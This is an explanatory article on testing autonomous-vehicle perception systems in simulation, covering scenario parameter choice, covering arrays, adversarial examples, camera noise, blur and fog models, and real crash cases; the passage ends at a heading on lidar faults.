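# Simulation-based testing of autonomous vehicle perception: noise injection, adversarial examples and directed test generation

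## Why perception is tested in simulation, and how the tests are built

An autonomous vehicle's perception system is the software that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) into estimates of the objects, lanes and signs around the vehicle. The vehicle plans its driving from those estimates, so an error in them can cause a crash. Simulation-based testing feeds the software synthetic or deliberately altered sensor data to find such errors and learn which ones matter. Testers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other road users. A scenario is a road, its conditions, the road users on it and what they do over time. A scenario parameter is any property of the scenario that a tester can set, such as fog or a pedestrian's walking speed.

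### From sensor data to steering

In a perception system, detection finds the objects in an image and returns a box, a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score for each. Segmentation labels every pixel, which gives a map of road, pavement, vehicles and people. Tracking links the detections in successive images. The vehicle depends on it to estimate objects' speed and direction, because a single image shows only their positions.

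*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a modular design in which a planner uses these estimates to choose a path or manoeuvre, and a controller converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. End-to-end designs replace some or all of this chain with a learned mapping from sensor data to driving decisions. A vehicle with an end-to-end design may produce no detection box for a tester to inspect, even if it drives into a pedestrian.

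*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) describes a modular system simple enough to trace an error through every step. A neural network draws boxes on the camera image. The controller converts the position and size of each box into a location on the road, and a tracker extrapolates the object's movement. The car brakes as hard as it can if the object is closer than a set distance and is in front of the car or soon will be. If the predicted collision is very near, the car also steers away. The car therefore brakes late if the network draws a pedestrian's box too small, because the controller places the pedestrian too far away, and it doesn't brake at all if the network draws no box.

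The harm from tracking errors is less visible. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives the official account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to METRO Magazine, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the software changed its classification of her several times, from car to bicycle to "other", and reset the track at each change. Each reset discarded her earlier positions, which the software needed to estimate her velocity. With 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to swerve around her as if she were a stationary obstacle. Uber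 later told investigators that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune reported in 2019.

### The case for simulation, and its limit

The obvious way to test such a system is to drive it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving that would take. Let $F$ be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile, and $R = 1 - F$ the probability of getting through the mile without one. A vehicle then covers $n$ miles without failure with probability $R^n$. A fleet that manages this can claim reliability $R$ with confidence $C = 1 - R^n$, so that

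$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln R}.$$

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 mph. If one death occurred, the same binomial reasoning would require roughly 435 million miles. These distances only put an upper bound on the rate. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

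Robotaxi fleets have since grown well past 100 cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost the distance in the RAND calculation. This is plenty for assessing the more common kinds of crash. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes per million miles with a serious injury or worse, against a human benchmark of 0.21. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study in which some 50 million miles were enough to compare Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles with human drivers' 4.06. Deaths are harder to assess, because the 275 million miles must be free of them and driven by a system whose failure rate stays the same, while a working fleet keeps changing its software. Whatever outcome is counted, the miles also accumulate only after release, so developers cannot use them to judge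 whether the next version is ready to deploy.

New software versions need fresh evidence. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. In November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software. A simulator can run the same school-bus scenes against every new version before any car uses it on the road.

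Simulation also lets testers run scenes that would be unethical to stage. Finding out when a car would hit a child requires a child in the road, and people exposed to a car's failures on public streets have not agreed to take part. In simulation, a tester can repeat the dangerous moment thousands of times, changing one detail each time.

Running tests in a simulator does not show that its images, traffic and vehicle physics match the real road, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a mismatch, called the reality gap, can make test results misleading. A simulator that is easier than real driving creates false confidence because real failures never appear in it. Faults in the simulator itself cause false alarms, and engineers spend their time on failures that would not happen on the road.

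### Kinds of test

A component-level test examines the perception system alone, usually on separate images. For example, a detector might find the pedestrian in 970 of 1,000 images. A system-level test runs the whole driving system and evaluates it by what the vehicle does. The two can give different results because the effect of the 30 misses depends on when they occur. A tracker can bridge the gaps if the misses are scattered singly through a long approach, but if they occur together just as the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the vehicle may kill her.

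Tests also differ in whether the vehicle's actions affect what it sees next. In an open-loop test, the tester fixes the inputs in advance, for instance by replaying a recorded drive, so the software's decisions don't affect them. In a closed-loop test, if the software brakes, the simulated car slows and the next camera image shows the scene from its new position. Only a closed-loop test shows whether the vehicle recovers from an error. In one closed-loop run by Tuncali and colleagues, the detector failed on a white car ahead, but the ego vehicle steered clear of it. When they changed only positions and pedestrian walking speed, keeping the same colours and car models, the detector failed on the white car again and the ego vehicle rear-ended it.

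The last distinction is how much of the set-up is physical. Engineers speak of model-in-the-loop tests when driving logic and surroundings are both computational models, and of software-in-the-loop tests when the actual driving software runs in a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop tests add physical equipment, such as the vehicle's own computer, and vehicle-in-the-loop tests put a real vehicle among partly or wholly virtual surroundings. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, compare four broad levels, from the computer to the street:

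| Level | What is real | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual | At most the software | Any scene, crashes included; early, potentially cheap, easy to monitor | Sensor data and responses may be unrealistic |
| Hardware in the loop | Software on representative hardware | Builds trust in the hardware at little risk | Inputs still partly artificial |
| Test track | Vehicle, sensors, road | Real input, including surprises; low risk to outsiders | Hard to repeat; faults harder to trace |
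| Public road | Everything | Real input in real traffic | No control of conditions; risk to others |

Their own trial shows why a developer might want more than one level. The vehicle was a golf cart that combined the YOLO detection network with a stereo camera and lidar. They first tested its software in a fully virtual environment, then put the cart on rollers in a laboratory and stood a panel printed with the back of a car in front of it. YOLO often labelled the whole panel "bed", probably because of the white space around the printed car. The laboratory test also exposed a design fault in which a single mistaken "too close" reading triggered a brake command, and the cart then could not accelerate until it had come to a complete stop. Neither problem had appeared in the virtual tests. The braking fault is the more informative of the two because it could occur on any road, whereas the "bed"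 label came largely from a badly made prop.

The virtual environment processed only about 57 seconds of real-time data per minute, so the delay accumulated. The timing also varied from run to run, so the tests were not repeatable. This weakens one of the main arguments for simulation, because a different result after a software change might come from the simulator rather than from the change.

### One pedestrian, five stages

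Tuncali and colleagues used a scene in which a pedestrian steps out between two parked cars. The same scene can illustrate the whole pipeline, including stages they left out.

The tester first chooses which properties of the scene to vary, looking for ones that could change the outcome. Their values must stay within the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the makers designed the driving system. Tuncali and colleagues picked sixteen properties: the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, fog or no fog, the starting positions of the ego vehicle and one other car, and the pedestrian's walking speed. With only four values for each position and for the speed, that makes 31 billion combinations, so the tester lists the parameters and their ranges and selects a manageable first batch of scenes.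 This batch may come from a covering array (a short list of tests that includes every combination of values of any two parameters).

Next, the tester measures how much ordinary image degradation the detector can tolerate. The tester takes camera images of the pedestrian from these scenes and applies image perturbations, which are deliberate changes such as noise, blur, fog or a colour shift, at increasing strength until the detector no longer draws a box around her. This gives a tolerance for each kind of fault, which the later stages can use to set the size of the changes they allow and to pick the conditions worth simulating in full.

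Random noise, however, seldom happens on the most harmful pattern. So the third stage constructs one. For an image $x$ with correct answer $y$, an optimiser looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x + \delta),\, y\big),$$

where $f$ is the detector, $L$ measures its error and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The outcome is an adversarial example, an input that optimisation has changed so that the model gets it wrong. It answers whether any change within the limit hides the pedestrian, however unlikely that change may be in traffic. The images that defeat the detector then become candidates for closed-loop tests. Tommaso Dreossi and colleagues worked in roughly this order: they looked for suspect cases on static images and then checked in simulation whether the vehicle behaved unsafely.

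The fourth stage concerns whether the vehicle hits her, and the margin can be narrow. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, starts braking 0.3 seconds after she appears, and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It covers 2.5 metres before braking and 5 metres while braking, so if she appears 9 metres ahead, it stops 1.5 metres short of her. If the detector misses her for a further 0.3 seconds, which is three images at ten per second, only 4 metres remain for braking, and the car hits her at about 13 km/h.

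A search looks for parameter values that turn a passing run into a failing one. In directed test generation, each new test depends on the results of earlier ones. For example, if a faster pedestrian reduced the safety margin, the search tries similar walking speeds next. Engineers call the search falsification when it aims to find a run that violates a formally stated requirement. It produces complete failing runs with their exact settings, so an engineer can replay them.

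Scoring determines what counts as a failure and how serious it is. In a falsification search, the score is a robustness value, which is positive when a run satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. Its size is the margin. If the requirement is "do not touch the pedestrian", the first run above might score +1.5 metres. The search needs a score after every run, so scoring also takes place during the previous stage. The result is a ranked set of failures for engineers to investigate, use in retraining or keep as tests for the next software version. Collisions that would have happened even without perception errors deserve little weight. For example, if the pedestrian had appeared 4 metres ahead, the car would have hit her at about 25 km/h even with no missed detections.

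A real crash shows how much the verdict on a perception system depends on the requirement it is judged against. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 mph struck a nine-year-old who had crossed between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact, whereas its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. On that account the perception system did well. But the comparison takes the situation as given, including the car's approach speed, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) raises the question of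 whether the car was cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time. Neither a detection score nor a comparison with a human driver's impact speed can answer that question.

Few toolchains include all five stages. Tuncali and colleagues chose parameters, searched and scored, but did not construct adversarial images. Their only image fault was fog, which was either on or off, and the camera was the only sensor they simulated. The golf-cart team derived its scenarios from the design specification and a safety analysis, ran them and studied the results, but did not use automatic search.

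## Choosing which parts of a driving scene to vary

A driving scene has many more properties than anyone can test, such as the height of the sun, the wetness of the road and the cut of a pedestrian's coat. Any property the tester doesn't vary keeps the same value in every run, so the tests will miss failures that occur only at other values. Tuncali and colleagues picked their jaywalking scene because it was hard for the car and plausible on a real street, and they expected designers to choose scenarios by intuition. Several methods can check and extend that intuition.

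### Where scenario parameters come from

The operational design domain limits which conditions need testing, so a car designed for rain but not for snow needs no snow tests. But it lists conditions without ranking them, so it doesn't show whether drizzle or low sun impairs a camera more.

Hazard analysis helps engineers choose what to vary by working backwards from harm. They take one output of the perception system, such as a pedestrian's position, and ask what the car would do if that output were missing, late, wrong or spurious. If the car would crash, they look for conditions that could cause the error. The system may miss a pedestrian because a parked van hides her, the sun shines into the lens, or she wears dark clothes in front of a dark wall. These causes suggest varying the van's height, the sun's elevation, and the contrast between her clothes and the background. The method finds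 only the causes that the engineers think of.

The physics of the sensors also helps determine which parts of a scene to vary. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) notes that an object's area in a camera image falls with the square of its distance, and that lidar points also become sparser with distance. A pedestrian who fills 4,000 pixels at 20 metres fills 1,000 at 40 metres and 250 at 80. The distance at which a pedestrian first comes into view is therefore worth varying. So is the ego vehicle's motion, because a hard turn changes the effective range of sensors on the roof.

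Testers can also measure how much a suspected weakness matters before they build scenarios around it. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, did this for SqueezeDet, the detection network in the jaywalking tests, using images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Precision (the share of the network's boxes that matched a real car) fell from 85.7% at sunny noons to 72.8% at rainy midnights. Recall (the share of real cars that it found) barely changed, from 94.3% to 92.8%. Varying rain and darkness together in that game is thus useful for exposing false or badly placed boxes, but much less useful for exposing missed cars. Because weather and time changed together, the result can't show which of them caused the drop in precision.

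Crash reports and recordings of ordinary driving add combinations of events that engineers might not invent. But most describe human drivers, whose mistakes differ from a detector's. A report of a driver who fell asleep and crossed the centre line can provide a useful test for an autonomous car coming the other way, but it seldom records how well the sleeping driver's car stood out from its background.

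### What stands out to a person and what stands out to a machine

Human judgement is a poor guide to what a detector finds easy. In January 2025 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published track tests of automatic emergency braking in three 2023 cars. A dummy crossed in front of each car at night in different clothes, with the car travelling at 25 mph. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed. On low beams, two of the cars performed as follows:

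| Car and added light on the crossing | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

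Strips on the limbs help drivers because they move in a pattern that people recognise at once as somebody walking. Two of the three cars did not slow for them at all, but the third, a Subaru Forester, stopped in every trial but one, so the weakness lies in particular systems rather than in machine perception generally. In night tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, the effects of high-visibility clothing also varied, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

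The table also shows why a tester should vary clothing and lighting together. The Mazda did better with the reflective jacket than with black clothes below 20 lux, but worse at 20 lux. In the jaywalking scene, the pedestrian's shirt and trousers could each be one of five colours, including black and white, but neither could be reflective. Tests using that scene could not have found the failure that both cars showed in every row.

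One way to see what a network responds to is to map the pixels that affect its output. If $s(x)$ is the detector's confidence that image $x$ contains a pedestrian, the simplest map gives each pixel $(i,j)$ the weight

$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|,$$

which measures how fast the confidence changes as that pixel changes slightly. Suppose the largest weights lie on the road around her feet and not on her body. Shadows and road surface then deserve a place among the parameters. (Testers can also alter those pixels directly, which is a kind of noise test.) The map describes only small changes to one image, though, and it shows where the network is sensitive without showing which property of the scene is responsible.

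Varying parts of a scene can help identify why a perception model fails. Fremont and Yue's team started with an image in which SqueezeDet mistook one car for three. They held most of the scene fixed, varied one aspect at a time, and generated 150 images for each variant. If the error persists while an aspect varies, that aspect probably did not cause it. Precision was 80.3% when the car's model and colour varied, but 50.5% when the background did. Further variants suggested that the car's closeness to the camera and the viewing angle contributed to the error. The team then replaced a tenth of the training images with pictures of close cars. Precision on the general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell by about a point. The higher precision is decent evidence that the team had found a real cause of the error.

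Their figures also show that changing one thing at a time can mislead. The background seemed irrelevant for the original car, but it mattered for the others. Precision was 80.3% when only model and colour varied, and 61.3% when the background varied too.

### Bins, benches and trees

Drivers ignore roadside objects such as bins, benches, trees and hydrants. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary objects like these, in ordinary places, could make an autonomous vehicle break the law. They tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the LGSVL simulator. They added up to seven objects to each scene and described each with four parameters: its distance ahead of the car's starting point, its distance to the side, its rotation and its type. Seven objects therefore have 28 parameters.

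To keep the scenes natural, the team turned public guidelines into twelve rules that a program could check. Most came from Singapore's codes for street works and planting, and others from waste companies' advice on where to leave bins. Trees, for example, must stand at least 3 metres from a lamp post, and bins at least half a metre from one another. A search then moved and swapped objects within those rules to bring Apollo closer to a traffic violation.

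Apollo broke 15 of the 24 Chinese traffic laws that the simulator could test, usually by hesitating or failing to proceed. It mistook bins for pedestrians or bicycles and waited for them to move, and it could mistake two neighbouring bins for one vehicle. In one scene, an arrangement of bins led it to read a red light as green, which the team attributes to an overloaded perception system. Autoware, another open-source driving system, made similar mistakes when the team placed objects at random in front of it, classifying a bin, a mailbox and a pine tree as pedestrians.

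The team split the laws into 82 separate ways of breaking them. On average, Apollo broke the laws in seven of these ways with no added objects, 13.25 with one object and 19.75 with seven. The objects increased the number of violations, but a fair part of the total occurred without them. The red-light case needs more caution than the misread bins, because the point at which software overloads depends on the computer that runs it. Sun and colleagues ran Apollo and the simulator on separate machines and reproduced each problem at least three times, but they could not rule out effects of the test environment.

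### Writing a scene as a program

After listing the parameters, the tester sets a range of values for each one. Some parameters are continuous, such as walking speed or light intensity, and others are categorical, such as car model or type of sign. The parameter space is the set of all combinations of their values, and a test is one point in it.

Many of those points describe unrealistic scenes. If a dozen cars are placed at random, some will face sideways or overlap. Sun's team generated 10,000 random scenes for each number of objects, in an area of 150 by 60 metres. With one object, 56% of the scenes obeyed all twelve rules, compared with 32% for two objects and 1.6% for seven. This decline is close to what we would expect if each object independently had a 56% chance of obeying the rules, since $0.56^7$ is about 1.7%.

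Scenario languages let the tester state what a sensible scene looks like and leave the rest to chance. A program in Scenic, the language that Fremont and Yue's team designed, describes a probability distribution over scenes. Here is a small one in its original syntax:

```
ego = Car
parked = Car offset by (2, 4) @ (10, 25),
         facing (-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
require (distance to parked) > 12
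```

The Scenic program places a second car 2 to 4 metres to the right of the ego vehicle and 10 to 25 metres ahead, turned up to 5 degrees from the direction of the road. Its last line rules out any scene in which the two cars are within 12 metres of each other. The program doesn't specify the cars' models and colours, so Scenic draws them from default distributions. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of language models that write such code, shows four different scenes generated from a single script.

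Scenic also has built-in rules that objects must lie inside the permitted area, must not overlap, and must be visible from the ego vehicle. It enforces all its rules by rejection sampling, drawing a scene, checking it, and drawing again if it fails. If a fraction $a$ of draws is valid, a valid scene takes $1/a$ draws on average. That is fewer than two draws at the 56% that Sun's team found for one object, and about 62 at 1.6%. Drawing a scene takes little computation compared with simulating it, so this is often tolerable. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds, for any reasonable scenario. They could cut the number by a factor of three or more by first removing positions that can't work, such as points too near the road's edge for a car to fit.

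Later versions of the language also describe behaviour over time. In an example from *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a badly parked car pulls into the ego vehicle's lane once the gap between them falls below a set distance. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues described a hesitant pedestrian with three parameters: when she sets off, how far she walks before stopping, and how long she hesitates. The choice of parameters also depends on what the test equipment can reproduce. The researchers fixed the pedestrian's starting point and her speed, 1 metre per second, partly because they meant to repeat the tests on a track with a dummy.

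Scenic requires programming, and the main alternative, the industry file format OpenSCENARIO, is verbose. *Bridging Simulation and Usability* (Abouelazm, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) presents a graphical tool for road-safety specialists. The tool converts the map into a network of permitted starting points along lanes and pavements, and users choose among them. This prevents many invalid placements, so the tool has fewer to reject afterwards. Geometric checks alone do not make a scene plausible, however, because a program that samples weather and lighting independently can still put crisp shadows in thick fog.

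### From crash reports to scenarios

Language models can now write much of this material from crash reports. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) uses a US government database of 2,538 crash investigations. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the written summary and sketch of a crash and fills in a fixed form with the weather, road layout, vehicles, their movements and the traffic violation. The model then checks every entry against the report. An ordinary program inserts the entries into a Scenic template and runs the result in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The model has few chances to make syntax errors because it never writes the final code.

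On 50 cases, the forms matched hand-written ones 100% for weather and road layout, 98% for traffic rules and 97% for the vehicles and their behaviour. The pipeline then varied speeds and distances to make 2,000 versions of each scene.

Even accurately extracted reports may produce poor perception tests, because they omit much of what a camera would have seen. The software fills the gaps with defaults, such as 10 metres per second if the report gives no speed and oncoming traffic if it gives no direction. It sets "daytime" to noon, so a crash under a low sun loses its glare. Violations in the reconstructed scenes also do not necessarily reveal faults in the driving system. In one case, Safa and colleagues reproduced a brake failure by forcing the vehicle into a junction, so the violation shows that the scene follows the report but provides no evidence about perception.

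*Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) started from 387 reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles of crashes involving autonomous vehicles. The language model DeepSeek identified the types of road user correctly in 97.6% of cases, their sequences of actions in 90.2% and their positions in 87.8%. The team corrected the errors by hand. Of the 33 starting scenarios, 31 matched their reports, and changes to weather, speed, vehicle type and obstacles expanded the set to 4,373. *ScenicRules* (2026) found similar errors in programs that a language model wrote from collision reports, mainly in complicated spatial relations and behaviours. Such errors matter because a metre's difference in position can decide whether a van hides a pedestrian. Both GPT-4o mini and the DeepSeek model are well behind current systems, so newer models may make fewer errors, but they still can't recover facts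 missing from the reports.

Ji and colleagues excluded reports of rear-end collisions, which left 180 reports. That makes sense for a study of complicated interactions, but it may discard useful evidence for a perception test, because a car that brakes for an object that isn't there is likely to be hit from behind.

### Covering arrays: 47 tests for 31 billion combinations

Once the list is complete, the tester has to pick actual runs, as the jaywalking scene illustrates. The ego vehicle drives along a one-way road between two lanes of mostly parked cars. One car ahead has stopped for two people on a crossing. The jaywalker steps out from between two parked cars on the right, crosses in front of the ego vehicle as far as the leftmost lane, then turns round and walks back.

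Of the sixteen parameters, the twelve car models, car colours and clothing colours have five values each (the colours are red, green, blue, white and black), and fog has two. Tuncali and colleagues reduced the three continuous ones, two starting positions and the walking speed, to four values each. The number of combinations is

$$5^{12} \times 2 \times 4^3 = 31{,}250{,}000{,}000.$$

At one simulation per second, running them all would take about 990 years.

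A covering array of strength $t$ guarantees only the combinations of values of any $t$ parameters. Tuncali's team used $t = 2$, so somewhere in the list there is a test with fog and a white first car, another with fog and a black first car, and so on for every pair of parameters. To count the pairs of values, multiply the number of parameter pairs of each kind by the number of value pairs that each one has:

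| Values of the two parameters | Parameter pairs | Value pairs in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 66 | 25 | 1,650 |
| 5 and 4 | 36 | 20 | 720 |
| 5 and 2 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| 4 and 4 | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 and 2 | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| **All** | **120** | | **2,562** |

The array that Tuncali's team generated covers all 2,562 pairs of parameter values with 47 tests. So few tests are enough because each one sets all sixteen parameters and therefore covers 120 pairs. Any such array needs at least 25 tests, because two parameters with five values each have 25 pairs of values and a test can contain only one of them.

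The 47 tests cannot cover every combination of three values. Any three parameters with five values each have $5^3 = 125$ combinations, and 47 tests can cover at most 47 of them, or 38%. The whole scene has 55,080 combinations of three values. Each test contains 560, so 47 tests cover at most 26,320, which is less than half. If the detector fails only when a particular car is white, the car beside it is black and the jaywalker's shirt is white, the array will probably miss the failure. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 125 tests.

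The usefulness of a strength-two array depends on how many conditions a typical failure needs. Tuncali's team cites studies of real software in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of failures. A strength-two array doesn't guarantee every combination of three or four, so it could miss some of these failures. The figure also may not carry over to neural networks. In ordinary software, a fault often sits in a branch of code that a few conditions trigger, whereas a detector computes its answer from the whole image. The team also suspected that detectors might be sensitive to particular combinations of object properties.

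Even a pair that the array covers can cause an error without causing a crash. In one of the 47 runs, the detector failed on a white car but the ego vehicle steered clear, so the run counted as a pass when judged by collisions alone. A tester who also records the detector's output in each run can find the weakness in the first 47 tests.

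## Adding noise and other image faults

A covering array determines which scenes to run, but all of those scenes are simulated with a clean lens and a working camera. Real camera images are grainy in the dark, smeared when the car shakes, and blotchy when there is water on the lens. These faults vary in severity, unlike the fog in the jaywalking tests, which was either on or off.

### Four places for a fault to enter

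A simulator can draw rain as part of the scene, with falling drops, a wet road and dimmer light. In a good simulator, each camera sees the same shower from its own position, and the road reflects other cars' headlights. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (2023) notes that an engineer can turn up a simulator's rain setting, but that it is hard to match the setting to a measured rainfall, such as 20 mm an hour. Simulators at that time also couldn't fully reproduce drops on the windscreen in front of a camera.

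A tester can instead add the fault to a model of the sensor, which converts the light reaching each pixel into an electrical charge and then into a number. This works well for simulating darkness, because the noise in dark images has physical causes that can be described by a formula. The tester needs the camera's gain and noise figures and, ideally, raw sensor data, which few labelled datasets contain.

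Most tools alter the image after the camera's own software has processed it. They work with almost any dataset or simulator, and many are fast enough to run while the simulated car drives. But a tool that receives only pixels has no distance data, so it can't put more fog in front of a pedestrian 40 metres away than in front of a car at 10 metres. It also leaves the lidar and radar data unchanged.

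The last option is to change the list of objects that the perception system sends to the planner instead of the sensor data, for instance by deleting the pedestrian or moving her a metre to the left. This shows how a perception error affects the driving, but not whether rain would cause that error. It also cannot be used on an end-to-end system that has no such list.

### Noise from the light itself

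The simplest noise model adds an independent random number to each pixel:

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + n_{ij}, \qquad n_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

This is Gaussian noise. Its standard deviation $\sigma$ is the same in the brightest and darkest parts of the picture, which is convenient but wrong for light. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that receives $\lambda$ of them on average receives $k$ in any one exposure with probability

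$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

This is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and the signal-to-noise ratio is $\lambda / \sqrt{\lambda} = \sqrt{\lambda}$. A pixel that collects 100 photons has a standard deviation of 10 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. With a quarter of the light, it collects 25 photons and both fall to 5. Better electronics can't remove this noise. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) points out that even a perfect sensor would have it.

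Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 10$ matches the shot noise in the 100-photon pixel but is too strong in the shadows and too weak in the highlights. It gives the 25-photon pixel a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5 instead of 5, and a 10,000-photon pixel a ratio of 1,000 instead of 100.

The electronics do contribute noise of their own. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) splits the total into photon noise, read noise from measuring the charge, banding across the image, and the rounding error of converting a voltage into a whole number. If we keep only the first two, count one electron per photon and write $r$ for the standard deviation of the read noise, the ratio becomes

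$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\lambda + r^2}}.$$

With read noise $r = 5$, the signal-to-noise ratio is 8.9 at 100 photons, 3.5 at 25 and 0.7 at 4. Read noise has little effect in daylight but dominates in deep shadow.

The formulas also show why simply dimming a daytime image doesn't produce a realistic night image. Dividing the 100-photon pixel by four gives a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 10, twice that of a real 25-photon pixel. Thinning corrects this by keeping each recorded photon with probability one quarter. The variance is then $\tfrac{1}{16} \times 100$ from the original noise plus $\tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times 100$ from the random discarding, which adds up to the correct 25.

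In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) thinned raw photographs in this way to test a person detector in the dark. On real photographs, the detector's scores barely changed with the light. But fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in the test set averaged below 100 electrons per pixel, so the set included few dark examples. The team then darkened images of 500 brightly lit people to a series of levels. Mean average precision, a score that combines missed and false detections, fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons to 10% or less at 10. Below 3.5 electrons, the detector found nobody. The team did not raise the gain to compensate in this test, as a real camera would, so detection in a car may fail at a different light level.

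Their check on realism is more persuasive. They darkened images of well-lit people to match real dark photographs of people, this time adjusting the gain as well, and compared the detector's scores on the two sets. On most measures the scores agreed within the error bars, and thinning came closer to the real images than simple dimming. The scores differed when the team required very precise bounding boxes, possibly because annotators label dark photographs less accurately.

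A camera's software changes the noise from its sensor, so it matters where a simulation adds noise. The software fills in missing colours from neighbouring pixels, smooths out grain and adjusts brightness, which can turn independent specks on the sensor into soft coloured blotches in the picture. According to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), adding noise to the finished image often overlooks these changes. A detector that works well on images with sharp artificial specks may still perform poorly on images with these blotches.

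### Blur, fog and water on the lens

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$x'_{ij} = \sum_{u,v} k_{uv}\, x_{i-u,\,j-v}, \qquad \sum_{u,v} k_{uv} = 1.$$

The grid of weights $k$ is the kernel, and its shape determines the kind of blur. A disc imitates an out-of-focus lens, and a line imitates movement during the exposure. Suppose a pedestrian's leg is 6 pixels wide and the kernel is a horizontal line 12 pixels long. At most half of the averaged pixels belong to the leg, so its contrast with the background halves. The same blur only softens the edges of a large van, which is one reason a single blur setting can hide distant people but leave vehicles easy to find.

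Fog reduces the contrast of distant objects more than that of near ones. It multiplies the contrast of an object at distance $d$ by $e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ measures the density of the fog. By a standard convention, visibility $V$ is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, so $V = 3.912 / \beta$. When visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian's contrast falls to 46% of its original value at 20 metres, 21% at 40 and 4% at 80. An image filter that halves the contrast everywhere is therefore about right at 20 metres but far too mild at 80, where early detection would help most.

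Water drops on the lens cling, merge and slide, so they can cover the same part of the view for many successive images. Suppose they hide the pedestrian in three images out of ten. If a tool scatters new drops over every image, the chance that they hide her in three successive images is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. If the drops stay in place, a drop that hides her in one image will probably hide her in the next two, and the chance approaches 30%. Three missed images were enough to cause a collision in the braking example at 30 km/h. Placing drops independently in each image could therefore make a dangerous fault look harmless, because the tracker would bridge most of the gaps.

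### Lidar faults

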